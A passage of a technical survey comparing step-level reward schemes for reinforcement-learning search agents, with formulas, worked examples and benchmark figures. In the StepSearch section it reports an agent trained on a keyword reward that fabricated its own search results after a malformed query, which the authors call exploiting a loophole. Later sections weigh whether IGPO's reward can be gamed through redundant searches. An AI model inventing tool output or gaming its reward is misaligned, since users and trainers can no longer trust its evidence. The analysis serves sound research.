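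Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compare their agents with the released Search-R1 models. They report average improvements over search agents trained with other rewards of 11.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 4.2 points at 7 billion. Search-R1 was trained on about 170,000 questions, none from MuSiQue, so the training data differ as well as the rewards. On HotpotQA, which Search-R1 trained on, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 base agent scores 0.432 and the equivalent StepSearch agent scores 0.380. StepSearch leads on the other three datasets by 1.0 to 3.7 points.

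ReSearch is a fairer comparison, since it was trained on a similar number of MuSiQue questions without step rewards. Among the 7-billion-parameter instruct agents, StepSearch averages 0.345 and ReSearch 0.331. On MuSiQue, StepSearch scores 0.226 and ReSearch 0.184, but the original ReSearch paper reported 0.223 with its own retrieval settings.

*StepSearch* also reports results with parts of the reward removed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the keyword reward barely changes the mean (0.357 instead of 0.362) and raises HotpotQA from 0.380 to 0.404. Removing the gain lowers the mean to 0.340, and removing the redundancy penalty lowers it to 0.315, slightly below plain PPO. For the smaller model, adding only the gain to PPO brings the mean to 0.298, adding both the gain and the penalty brings it to 0.300, and adding only the penalty leaves it at 0.190. The penalty thus seems essential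 for the larger model and almost irrelevant for the smaller one, but without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of this is chance. In another variant, the smaller model answered each sub-question as it went along, and rewarding those answers gave a mean of 0.280 without using any gold documents.

With the keyword reward alone, training sped up at first, but the model then began to produce incoherent text and failed to converge. In one rollout, the question was when the leader who wanted to unify Germany was born. The agent ran a real search and concluded from the results that the leader was Otto von Bismarck. It then wrote a malformed search request, which never reached a search engine, and made up the results itself, including a garbled version of Bismarck's name. After repeating the request several times, it answered 1 April 1815. This is Bismarck's actual date of birth, but it was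 marked wrong because the reference answer is 1862, the year he became Prussia's prime minister.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the model exploiting a loophole in the format rules. A deeper weakness is that the keyword reward depends only on the wording of the agent's queries, so the agent earns the same reward whether the search results are real or invented. The document reward depends on the results, and training with it was more stable.

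### Counting the facts found

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) replaced similarity with yes-or-no tests, which require more precise annotation. They started from sentences in a 2019 copy of Wikipedia that mention two entities, and kept the pairs that the Wikidata database also links by a relation, such as father or employer. They joined these relations into questions of one to four hops. In a chain, the answer to one sub-question becomes the subject of the next, and each link must have exactly one answer. In a conjunction, such as a university that two people both attended, each condition alone must match several candidates, but both together must match only one.

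GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, described each starting entity without naming it, and the questions were assembled from templates. Each of the 14,000 training questions comes with its sub-questions and their answers, the order in which the sub-questions depend on one another, and the exact places where supporting Wikipedia passages mention those answers.

A sub-question counts as covered once the agent has retrieved all of its supporting passages. A passage counts as retrieved if a returned chunk comes from the right page and paragraph and contains the start of a marked mention of the answer. Evidence coverage after search $t$ is then

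$$\phi_{\text{Cov}}(t)=\frac{\text{sub-questions covered by search }t}{\text{all sub-questions}}.$$

A stricter version, prerequisite coverage, counts a covered sub-question only once all the sub-questions it depends on also count. The third signal, answer match, ignores sub-questions. It is 0 until a retrieved document contains an accepted form of the final answer, and 1 from then on. For each signal, a search earns the amount by which it raises the previous maximum:

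$$e_t=\max\Big(0,\ \phi(t)-\max_{u<t}\phi(u)\Big).$$

One training question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. It has three sub-questions: who the monarch was, who his father was, and what the father's dynasty was. An agent's first query combined all three. The results included a passage identifying Naratheinkha as the king who reigned in those years and another placing Narathu in the Pagan dynasty, but none identifying Narathu as Naratheinkha's father. Coverage was 0.67 because the results contained two of the three facts. Prerequisite coverage was 0.33 because the dynasty could not count until the agent had found the father.

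If a second search had then found the missing link, it would have earned 0.33 under coverage and 0.67 under prerequisite coverage. Prerequisite coverage withholds credit for a fact until the agent can establish its relevance, but it then credits a later search for a document that an earlier one found. Such cases are rare. Of 7,680 training rollouts, Huang and colleagues found 310 in which coverage was ever higher than prerequisite coverage, and only 21 in which a later search earned credit for earlier evidence. How the scores entered the update also mattered, and coverage gave the highest average accuracy when each search received its own credit.

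### Choosing the documents before writing the question

Another way to avoid manual annotation is to pick the supporting documents before writing the question. *GTA-RAG* (2026) extracts facts from a document collection, links documents that share related entities in a graph, and takes a random walk along the links. A language model then writes a question that needs the documents on the path, together with a search query for each one. The system runs every query through the retriever that the agent will use and discards the question if any query fails to return its intended document. Of the 2,000 questions kept, 1,899 need two documents, 93 need three and 8 need four.

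A search earns a reward of 0.25 for each new target document it finds, or −0.10 if it finds none. The final answer earns −1 if it is wrong, 1 if it is right but the agent has not retrieved every target document, and 2 if it is right and the agent has retrieved them all. The totals below are for a question with two target documents and a rollout with two searches.

| Documents found | Right answer | Wrong answer |
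|---|---|---|
| Both, one per search | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| One | 1.15 | −0.85 |
| None | 0.80 | −1.20 |

This reward always scores a right answer above a wrong one, and within each column better evidence scores higher. It can therefore separate rollouts that would tie under exact match. In one case, an agent correctly answered that Castle Hill is near Monticello after retrieving pages about an Australian high school and other places in Australia. That rollout would score well below one that had found the pages on Castle Hill in Virginia and on Monticello. It would still score above every wrong answer, so training would reinforce it if all the other rollouts in its group failed.

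Training used this reward for 20 steps, then exact match alone for 40 steps on HotpotQA questions. Replacing it with an answer-only reward in the first stage lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match on the three multi-hop sets from 49.7% to 46.2%. The share of questions for which the agent retrieved every target document fell from 74.1% to 58.7%. In a separate analysis of 1,000 held-out synthetic questions, that share was 54.3% with the answer-only reward, and 1,094 searches found nothing new, compared with 755 for the full method. The retrieval gains are unsurprising because the reward directly targets them, so the accuracy gain on ordinary questions is better evidence. The absolute scores are not comparable with those of Search-R1 on all of Wikipedia, because each test collection held only about 6,000 to 12,000 documents.

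Skipping the check against the retriever lowered exact match to 47.0%, almost as much as removing the reward did. When the agent cannot retrieve a target document, the reward penalizes searching.

### Using the answer instead of a document list

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, score the retrieved documents without any list of the right ones. Their method, ECA, gives a frozen copy of the current model the question $x$ and the set $D$ of documents retrieved so far, and computes the average log-probability of the $L$ tokens of the reference answer $y^*$:

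$$\Phi(D)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log\pi\big(y^*_\ell\mid x,\,D,\,y^*_{<\ell}\big).$$

The prompt leaves out the agent's reasoning and queries. If it included them, the agent could raise the score by writing down likely answers, even when its searches had found nothing.

In the version called ECA-Horizon, each search gets credit for the total change from just before it to the end of the rollout. With at most three searches and a scaling constant of 2, search $k$ receives

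$$U_k=\frac{\Phi(D_3)-\Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}.$$

Suppose the score starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, drops to −7 when the second returns a distracting passage, and stays there after the third. The three searches get 1/6, −1/2 and 0. ECA-Step, the other version, limits each change to between −2 and 2 before adding them up. The rise of 4 becomes 2 and the fall of 3 becomes −2, so they cancel out and the first search gets 0.

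Because each search is scored by looking ahead to the end of the rollout, a useless search can get credit for a good one that follows it. ECA therefore removes positive credit from any search that returned no new documents, but keeps negative credit. This does not help when a useless search returns new but irrelevant pages. ECA then compares each search with those at the same position in other rollouts of the same question, and adds a small bonus or penalty to the reasoning and query tokens of that step.

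Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models on 8,192 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. With 3 billion parameters, average exact match over the seven question sets was 38.22% for ECA-Horizon and 37.19% for GRPO. With 7 billion, it was 42.62% and 37.82%. The gap at 7 billion partly reflects a poor GRPO run, since RLOO, a similar algorithm whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, reached 40.56% when rewarded only for its answers. On MuSiQue, ECA-Horizon was slightly behind GRPO at the smaller size (13.41% vs. 14.32%) and ahead at the larger (16.88% vs. 13.49%).

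The effect on repeated queries also depended on model size. With 3 billion parameters, 42.4% of GRPO rollouts contained a repeated query, compared with 24.8% for ECA-Horizon. With 7 billion, repeated queries appeared in 0.7% of GRPO rollouts and 8.4% of ECA-Horizon rollouts. Every trained agent used all three searches on nearly every question, so ECA did not teach the agents to stop early.

A graded score produces a signal far more often than counting documents does. With the smaller model, ECA-Horizon gave some searches nonzero credit in 97.8% of the groups where all eight rollouts of a question failed. In the rollouts that Huang and colleagues examined, prerequisite coverage distinguished between rollouts in only 63 of 332 tied groups, and answer match did so in 49. But a signal is not always useful. When ECA-Step credited only the query and not the reasoning before it, 98.0% of the failed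 groups still had nonzero credit, but average exact match fell to 35.27%, below GRPO.

### What each score needs and where it misfires

The table shows how each score treats three common situations.

| Score | Annotation | Right fact on an unlisted page | Answer string in an unrelated passage | First link of a chain found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF gain | Text of the gold documents | Credit only for shared words | Little credit | Credit |
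| Coverage | Supporting passages for each sub-question | No credit | No credit | Credit |
| Prerequisite coverage | The same, plus dependencies | No credit, and later links stay blocked | No credit | Credit |
| Answer match | Accepted forms of the answer | Credit if the page contains the answer | Full credit | No credit |
| New target documents | List of target documents | −0.10 if the search finds no target | −0.10 if the search finds no target | Credit |
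| Probability of the answer | One form of the answer | Credit if the answer becomes more probable | Possible credit | Possibly none until a later search |

TF-IDF can score a paraphrase of the gold document too low because they share few distinctive words, and it can score a page on the wrong subject too high because it shares many ordinary words with the gold document. When a StepSearch agent looked up the radio station KBQI in Albuquerque, the search also returned pages for KBIK in Kansas and KBIF in Fresno. If the search had missed the KBQI page, either of these would still have earned some credit for resembling it, although neither helps answer the question. Paraphrase was probably a minor problem during training, because the agent searched a small collection built from MuSiQue that contained the gold documents word for word. It would matter more on the open web, where later methods rely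 on the sources that an answer cites.

Exact passage matching removes partial credit, but it also gives no credit for alternative sources. One question written by Huang and colleagues is where a historian of visual media has been a professor since 1966. A single search returned an introductory passage that identified him as Robert A. Rosenstone and gave the answer, the California Institute of Technology. Coverage was 0.5 because the annotation for the second sub-question points to a different passage about his career. An agent that searched again and found that passage earned the other half, although it already had the answer. Coverage therefore rewarded an unnecessary search in this case, whereas answer match would have given full credit for the first one.

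Answer match produces much higher scores than prerequisite coverage. In a sample of 3,840 rollouts from short training runs, the answer string appeared in the results of 54% of rollouts, while prerequisite coverage averaged 21%. Some of the gap comes from alternative sources like the Rosenstone passage, and some from coincidence, since a country or a year occurs in many unrelated passages. Huang and colleagues do not separate the two.

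ECA credits any page that makes the answer more probable, whatever its wording, but it can miss a bridge fact. In one MuSiQue question, the agent must locate the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. The first search shows that the code belongs to Cabo Verde, which makes the answer, "central Atlantic Ocean", more probable only if the model can already link Cabo Verde to that location. ECA-Horizon can still credit that search if a follow-up search finds the location, as happened in the trained agent's rollout. The GRPO agent repeated its first query twice and answered "Cabo Verde". ECA also identifies repeats by document number, so the second of two nearly identical articles still counts as new evidence.

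Scores based on document lists also depend on whether the agent can reach the documents. The agent cannot achieve full coverage if the copy of Wikipedia it searches lacks some of the gold evidence, as Zhao and colleagues often found. If all the evidence is missing, good and bad queries alike score zero.

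## Scoring a search by how much more probable it makes the correct answer

The information-gain reward scores each step by how much that step raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Like ECA, it needs only a reference answer, not a list of supporting documents. Wang and colleagues built Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) on this reward. IGPO scores the whole rollout so far, including the agent's reasoning and queries, while ECA scores only the retrieved documents.

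### Computing the reward

After each step, the training program takes the text of the rollout so far, adds a stock sentence saying that there is now enough information to answer, and puts the reference answer between answer tags. The model generates nothing at this point. As in ECA, the score is the average log-probability of the answer's $L$ tokens:

$$f_t=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta\big(a_j\mid x,\,o_{\le t},\,a_{<j}\big),\qquad r_t=f_t-f_{t-1}.$$

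Here $a_j$ is a token of the reference answer, $o_{\le t}$ is the rollout up to the end of step $t$, and $f_0$ uses the question alone. Averaging keeps long answers from producing larger rewards just because they have more tokens. The reward for the final answer is instead its F1 score, or a penalty if its format is wrong.

Suppose the score is −2.0 for the question alone, −1.2 after the first search and −1.5 after the second. The reward is $-1.2-(-2.0)=+0.8$ for the first search and $-1.5-(-1.2)=-0.3$ for the second. The probability of a typical answer token rises from about 0.14 to 0.30, then falls to 0.22. The two rewards add up to 0.5, the total change in the score since the start, so the rewards for a search that lowers the score and one that restores it cancel out.

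IGPO treats each reward as a fixed number and does not differentiate through it. As a result, the update makes the reasoning and queries that led to a gain more probable, rather than training the model to recite the reference answer. Before the update, IGPO rescales the gains within each group and passes credit for later gains back to earlier steps.

A rollout can earn step rewards even if its final answer is wrong. One agent had to decide whether *College Lovers* or *The Dixie Flyer* had the younger director. Its search for the films' release dates received −0.80, and its search for a director's year of birth received +0.42. The agent then answered wrongly because it reasoned that the man born earlier was the younger one.

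IGPO scores every step in one pass of the model by appending several copies of the correct answer to the end of the rollout, one for each score. An attention mask determines which earlier tokens a language model can use to predict each token. IGPO's mask limits each copy to the text up to its own step, so the model cannot use pages from the second step when it scores the first. Separate passes would give the same scores, but they would process the start of the rollout repeatedly and take about $T/3$ times as much computation for a rollout of $T$ steps. With the single pass, Wang and colleagues measured an increase of less than 0.02% in the time per training step.

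### Results with IGPO

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The agents searched with Google, had up to ten turns, and produced 16 rollouts per question. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with IGPO averaged an F1 of 60.2 over the seven question sets. Models trained in the same way with five algorithms that use final-answer rewards, including PPO and GRPO, scored between 47.3 and 52.0. The best previously published agent in the comparison, DeepResearcher, scored 53.9. Wang and colleagues copied the scores of published agents from earlier papers, so the comparison with the five algorithms they ran themselves is more reliable.

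The table shows what happens when either reward is removed. The two middle columns are unweighted means of the published scores.

| Model | Reward | Three mostly single-lookup sets | Four multi-hop sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Final answer only | 40.5 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| 3B | Information gain only | 38.5 | 31.8 | 34.6 |
| 3B | Both | 53.4 | 45.6 | 48.9 |
| 7B | Final answer only | 55.6 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
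| 7B | Information gain only | 53.4 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 7B | Both | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |

At both sizes, information gain alone scores higher than the final-answer reward on every multi-hop set and lower on every other set. This makes sense because multi-hop questions have more searches to distinguish between, and the gain-only version doesn't reward the answer itself. The large improvement from combining the rewards is harder to explain. The smaller model gains 13 points even on questions that mostly need one search, where there is little credit to divide among searches. Some of the benefit probably comes from having a signal in groups whose final-answer rewards are tied, or from steadier training. The smaller model's baseline is also suspiciously low. Its average F1 of 32.3 is below the 33.6% exact match that the same model reached with GRPO in the Search-R1 follow-up, although F1 can't be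 lower than exact match on the same answers.

Training on information gain alone did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that agents cannot exploit the reward. This is weak evidence, because an agent can exploit a reward without collapsing. They also argue mathematically that a higher total gain lowers the theoretical minimum error rate. The argument assumes a link between a step's reward and the information that step preserves, and a lower minimum does not guarantee fewer errors. The case for IGPO therefore depends on the experiments.

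### Comparing the results with random documents

A rise in the answer's probability need not come from the documents. Each step also adds reasoning, a query and a lot of text, all of which affect the model's predictions. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, isolate the documents by swapping them for random ones. Their agent writes a short summary after each search. For step $t$, they replace the documents and the summary with those from a search on another question, and leave everything else in place. With $C_t$ as the real context and $C_t^{(j)}$ as one of $N=3$ altered ones, the gain is

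$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\log\pi(a^*\mid C_t)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\pi\big(a^*\mid C_t^{(j)}\big),$$

where $a^*$ is the reference answer and the log-probabilities are again averages per token.

One question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The correct answer is Maximilian Wundt. After the first search, the score is −2.07 with the real documents and −3.59 with random ones, a gain of 1.52. The second search looks up Wilhelm Wundt's father, and the score is −0.41 with the real documents and −1.15 with random ones, a gain of 0.74. IGPO's formula would give the second search $-0.41-(-2.07)=1.66$. But the score would rise from −2.07 to −1.15 with random documents, so 0.92 of the 1.66, more than half, does not depend on what the search found.

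IG-Search adds the gain only to the advantages of the query tokens, because the query determines which documents come back. It divides the gain by the length of the query, so that longer queries don't receive a larger total reward. It also shrinks negative gains to a tenth of their size. When negative gains were left at full size, the agent learned to search less, and average exact match fell to 0.391, below the 0.403 reached without the gain reward.

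With a 3-billion-parameter base model trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, IG-Search averaged 0.430 exact match, compared with 0.405 for AutoRefine, the method it builds on. AutoRefine rewards summaries that contain the correct answer, as well as the F1 score of the agent's answer. Both results are averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.008 respectively, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. IG-Search improved on AutoRefine by 2.1 to 3.5 points at each of four model sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It also made fewer searches on questions that need a single lookup, with an average of 1.3 compared with AutoRefine's 2.0, and about as many on multi-hop questions.

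The results depend heavily on the comparison documents. Using the lowest-ranked results for the same query instead of random documents lowered exact match to 0.414, probably because those results are still partly on topic. Leaving out the documents and summary gave 0.403, no better than having no gain reward. This version is closest to IGPO's formula, although it keeps the step's reasoning and query in both contexts. Its poor result is hard to reconcile with IGPO's large gains, but the two methods also differ in which tokens they reward, how many rollouts they use and which search engine they train with.

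### Removing a step from the finished rollout

IGPO and IG-Search both score a step as soon as it ends, but some evidence becomes useful only after a later search. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, wait until the rollout is complete, replace one step with a placeholder and keep all the others. The step's score is the resulting drop in the answer's average log-probability $f$:

$$\Delta_t=f(\text{all steps})-f(\text{all steps except }t).$$

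In one rollout, the agent had to name the main character of the children's book *Green Eggs and Ham*. A search returned a passage in which Sam-I-Am keeps urging another character to try the dish. The score of the correct answer, Sam-I-Am, fell by 1.858 immediately after that step, so IGPO would have penalized a good search. The agent later worked out that Sam-I-Am and the unnamed character were different. In the finished rollout, deleting the step lowered the score by 1.556, so LOTAPO gave the step credit.

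LOTAPO discards any rescaled score whose sign differs from that of the original $\Delta_t$, because subtracting the group average can turn a score of zero into a reward or a punishment, or reverse a score's sign.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, LOTAPO averaged 0.326 exact match over the seven sets, compared with 0.273 for IGPO and 0.263 for Search-R1 under the same conditions. Without the filter, LOTAPO scored 0.285, so the filter accounts for most of its lead over IGPO. Over a third of the filter's benefit comes from Bamboogle, where using it led to 13 more correct answers on 125 questions. The Search-R1 follow-up reported 0.336 for the same model with GRPO and no step rewards, so all the agents in this comparison were fairly weak.

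Removing one step at a time can undervalue a search whose findings appear again later. If LOTAPO deleted the first search from the fragrance rollout, the next query would still include Britney Spears's name and the next passage would still include her birthplace. The score would hardly fall, even though the agent needed that first search to continue. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not model how steps interact.

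### Weighting the gain by what the agent does next

Reading the same fact twice can also raise the answer's probability, so IGPO may reward redundant searches. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BiCAA*, keep IGPO's gain, written $g_t$, but weight it by how much the step helps to predict the agent's next piece of text. Let $P_t^+$ be the average probability per token (a geometric mean) of that text when step $t$ is in the context, and $P_t^-$ the same average when it is not. The weight compares their ratio with the mean ratio $\bar h$ in the rollout:

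$$h_t=\frac{P_t^+}{P_t^-},\qquad \omega_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{h_t}{\bar h},\,0.5,\,1.5\Big),\qquad r_t=\begin{cases}\omega_t\,g_t & \text{if } g_t\ge 0\\ g_t/\omega_t & \text{if } g_t<0.\end{cases}$$

If the two searches with gains of +0.8 and −0.3 had weights of 1.2 and 0.8, their rewards would be $0.8\times1.2=0.96$ and $-0.3/0.8\approx-0.38$. Dividing negative gains by the weight gives a milder penalty to steps the agent went on to use.

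Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searching a local copy of Wikipedia, reached an average F1 of 53.0 with BiCAA. It scored 49.2 with the gain alone, 47.5 with the weights alone and 45.4 with only the final-answer reward. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each rollout lowered the score to 48.5, so the weights carry information about particular steps. Raising the coefficient on the step rewards from 0.25 to 1 lowered F1 to 45.9, almost as low as with only the final-answer reward. These scores are not comparable with IGPO's 60.2, which used Google. The BiCAA paper lists 45.7 for IGPO with local search.

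To check for redundancy, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 label the searches in 300 rollouts. Among searches with a positive gain, it labelled as repeats 34.9% of those with below-average weights and 13.5% of those with above-average weights. IGPO's gain therefore rewards many repeated searches, and BiCAA reduces that reward without removing it. However, the weight measures influence rather than usefulness, and a misleading page that sends the agent after the wrong person also makes the agent's next query easier to predict.

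The extra scoring took 22.3% of BiCAA's training time for this model, whereas IG-Search added only about 6.4% to the time of a training step, and LOTAPO added 3.7%.

### Predicting success instead of the answer

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, object to appending the answer at all. A model would rarely write the correct answer in the middle of an unfinished search, so they argue that the probabilities it assigns there are biased. PiCA instead trains a separate 3-billion-parameter model to read the rollout up to step $t$ and estimate the probability $p_t$ that it will end in a correct answer. The step reward is

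$$r_t=\log p_t-\log p_{t-1}=\log\frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}}.$$

If a search raises the estimated chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5, its reward is about 0.92. If the next search lowers the chance to 0.4, its reward is about −0.22. From the third step on, PiCA can also subtract a penalty that grows with each further search.

Each estimate accounts for the earlier steps, so the same query can earn different rewards in different rollouts. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that judge steps in isolation. But IGPO's score also depends on everything that came before, so the two methods differ in which model does the scoring and what it predicts.

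PiCA's scoring model needs more annotation than IGPO. DeepSeek-V3 produced about 60,000 rollouts on MuSiQue questions that StepSearch had split into sub-questions. A language model then marked the pivot steps, where search and reasoning yielded the answer to a sub-question. PiCA trains the scorer to raise its estimate at these steps and to match the actual result at the end. On 100 rollouts, its judgements agreed with the majority of five human annotators 91.6% of the time.

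Over three runs, PiCA averaged an exact match score of 0.396 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.426 with a 7-billion-parameter model. PPO without step rewards scored about 0.344 and 0.380, calculated from the relative improvements that Liu and colleagues report. PiCA's lead over other step-reward methods is less certain. TIPS, which also rewards increases in the answer's probability, scored 0.417 with the larger model. PiCA's relative lead is therefore 2.2%, which matches the figure in the paper's introduction but not the 4.4% in its abstract.

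It is also unclear how much the objection to appending the answer matters in practice, since PiCA averaged 13.6 and IGPO 13.5 on three sets of difficult web tasks. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest using information-gain rewards in future work to avoid the annotation that PiCA needs.

### Where the answer's probability misleads

If the model already knows the answer, even a good search can't make it much more probable. Liang and colleagues give the example of a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. With random documents, the model scored the correct answer, 1889, at −0.18. The maximum score is 0, so no search could have gained more than 0.18. The agent's sensible query returned a page that also mentioned 1887, and the score fell to −0.42. To avoid penalizing such queries, IG-Search sets every gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, which affected 28% of searches late in training.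 Without this rule, average exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.416. The rule probably discards some real progress too, since third searches on multi-hop questions had an average gain of only 0.31.

A weak model may not recognise good evidence, which makes its probabilities noisy. The noise does not seem to cancel out the benefit, since IG-Search's largest improvement, 3.5 points, was with the smallest model. Liang and colleagues also found that searches in successful rollouts had higher average gains than those in failed ones throughout training. This is limited evidence that higher gains indicate better searches, because a model that assigns the correct answer a high probability is more likely to give it, whether or not the evidence is good.

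An unrelated passage that contains the answer's words, or a lucky guess in the agent's reasoning, can also misleadingly raise the probability of the correct answer. In response, Wang and colleagues cite their test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred answers from the agents' reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter models, its success rate was 3.0 points higher with IGPO's reasoning than with GRPO's, and 6.9 points higher on MuSiQue. They add that IGPO's relative gains were larger on multi-hop questions and on question sets it had not trained on, where they would expect shortcuts to hurt most. These results suggest that IGPO doesn't make unsupported answers more common, but they don't show that individual rewards went to the right searches.

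The reward also depends on a single reference answer being right. One HotpotQA question asks who wrote *Childhood*, and the reference answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a book of the same title by Nathalie Sarraute, and IGPO gave the search a reward of −0.81. GRPO would also mark the answer wrong, but IGPO penalizes the search itself as well. Wang and colleagues consider such ambiguous questions the main reason IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6% of test questions, and they blame the data rather than the method.

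IG-Search can average the score over up to three accepted forms of an answer, which helps with names and dates. Averaging would not help much with questions that call for a paragraph or a report, where many wordings are equally good. Wang and colleagues list the need for a known answer as a limitation, as do Liang and colleagues, who suggest using the most common answer in the group when there is no reference. But if most rollouts made the same mistake, that would reward the searches that led to it.

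## Scoring steps with a judge model

A judge model is a language model that scores steps. It can recognise a fact in any wording, so it doesn't need a list of supporting documents, and some judges don't need the correct answer either. Methods that all aim to reward good steps differ a lot in what the judge evaluates, and therefore in what the score means.

### Four properties of a step

A judge model can check whether the agent's statements are factually correct, whether the retrieved text supports them, whether the query was useful for the question, and whether the agent needed to search at all. A single step can pass some of these checks and fail others.

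In an example from *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent was asked where the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)" was born. The agent ignored the name in brackets, found three other performers with songs called "Slow Down", and looked up where each was born. It searched for Selena Gomez last and concluded that she was born in Grand Prairie, Texas.

| Property | Selena Gomez search | Reason |
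|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | Yes | Gomez was born there |
| Supported | Yes | The search result gives the birthplace |
| Useful | No | The question is about Lacy J. Dalton |
| Necessary | No | The model gives the same birthplace without searching |

A claim can also be correct without being supported by the search results. In another example, an agent has just found that the latest PlayStation is the PlayStation 5, and adds from memory that AMD makes its graphics chip. This is true, but the search result names only the console. Similarly, a useful search can be unnecessary. If the agent in the fragrance example already knew where Britney Spears was born, it would not need to look this up, even though the answer requires that fact.

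### HiPRAG: unnecessary and missing searches

HiPRAG trains agents to avoid searching for something the model already knows and relying on memory when it is wrong. To detect these errors, the training program has to separate the steps. In the Search-R1 format, the model often interprets the last results, recalls a fact and plans the next query in one piece of reasoning. HiPRAG instead has the model write a series of tagged steps. A search step contains reasoning, a query, the results and a conclusion, while a step without a search contains only reasoning and a conclusion. After training, 96.3% of test rollouts followed this format.

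For each search step, the program asks the model being trained to answer the query without searching. GPT-4.1 mini compares this answer with the conclusion the agent reached after its search. If they mean the same thing, the search counts as unnecessary. For each step without a search, GPT-5 mini uses its own knowledge to check that the statements are true and the conclusion follows. If either check fails, the step counts as a missing search. A correct but incomplete step passes, because penalizing it would encourage the agent to search too much.

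The names of these detectors are somewhat misleading. The over-search detector tests whether the model can answer from memory, so it can miss repeated searches. In the "Slow Down" rollout, the second query was nearly identical to the first, but the detector would flag it only if the model could name the same performers from memory. The under-search detector also flags logical errors that no search would have prevented. Neither detector checks whether a search step's conclusion is true.

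The reward for a rollout is

$$R=A(1-\lambda_f)+\lambda_f F+\lambda_p\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N},$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer is right, $F$ is 1 if the format is right, $N$ is the number of steps and $N_{\text{good}}$ is the number that neither detector flags. In the main experiments, $\lambda_f=0.2$ and $\lambda_p=0.4$. A correct, well-formatted rollout with three good steps out of four gets $1+0.4\times0.75=1.3$. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.2, however good its steps were. The bonus can therefore break ties between correct rollouts but not between failed ones. A later section considers this kind of gating as a safeguard. The result is still one score for the whole rollout, so with GRPO the bad step gets the same credit as the three good ones.

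Wu and colleagues compared HiPRAG with agents trained in the same format without the bonus. The table gives percentages without and with the bonus. The over-search rate is the share of search steps that the detector flags, and the under-search rate is the share of non-search steps that it flags.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 61.2 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 2.3 | 43.3 → 32.6 |
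| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PPO | 53.3 → 64.5 | 7.6 → 6.2 | 33.9 → 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 58.5 → 64.4 | 8.4 → 4.1 | 52.1 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PPO | 59.3 → 64.1 | 6.1 → 4.9 | 47.5 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base, PPO | 60.3 → 65.4 | 3.8 → 3.2 | 44.0 → 41.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PPO | 56.4 → 64.8 | 7.3 → 6.0 | 57.6 → 49.7 |

The paper's abstract reports a fall in over-searching from more than 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from agents in earlier work, and the comparable starting point is 5.2%. An answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match. The agent that listed three birthplaces for "Slow Down" would have scored a point if any of them had been right. In a manual check of 100 answers, though, this measure agreed with human judgement 98% of the time.

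Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from detecting missing searches. With the 3-billion-parameter instruct model and PPO, accuracy was 59.3% without a bonus, 58.8% with only the over-search detector, 63.3% with only the under-search detector and 64.1% with both. The under-search detector rewards the agent for being right when it relies on memory. The over-search detector rewards it for avoiding unnecessary searches, and used alone it made the agent less likely to search, raising the under-search rate from 47.5% to 52.7%. Halving the size of the bonus, $\lambda_p$, to 0.2 left accuracy at 59.6%, barely above the baseline.

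### CW-GRPO: usefulness and support

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents CW-GRPO, a method in which a judge model makes two yes-or-no decisions about each search. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reads the rollout up to that search and does not see the correct answer.

A search passes the first test, retrieval utility, if its results are relevant and add something new. It passes the second, reasoning correctness, if the agent's reasoning is based on documents already retrieved and the query seeks missing information. The second test mainly measures whether the documents support the reasoning, more than whether it is true, because the instructions forbid the judge from using outside knowledge. An agent that relied on its memory of who makes the PlayStation's graphics chip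 could fail this test, whereas HiPRAG would accept the step.

Only searches that pass both tests count as contributions. In a successful rollout, CW-GRPO takes the credit that GRPO would spread over all the searches and divides it among those that contributed. If the rollout's advantage is 1 and two of its three searches pass, they get 1.5 each and the third gets 0. If none passes, the formula divides the credit equally among all the searches, so a rollout in which the model answers correctly from memory still reinforces its useless queries.

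CW-GRPO gives every search in a failed rollout the same negative advantage. Wang and colleagues argue that a judge cannot reliably tell which search caused the failure. A search may return nothing useful because the document collection lacks the fact, and a search that looks redundant may be a sensible check. This precaution is reasonable, but CW-GRPO still penalizes good searches in failed rollouts, as GRPO does.

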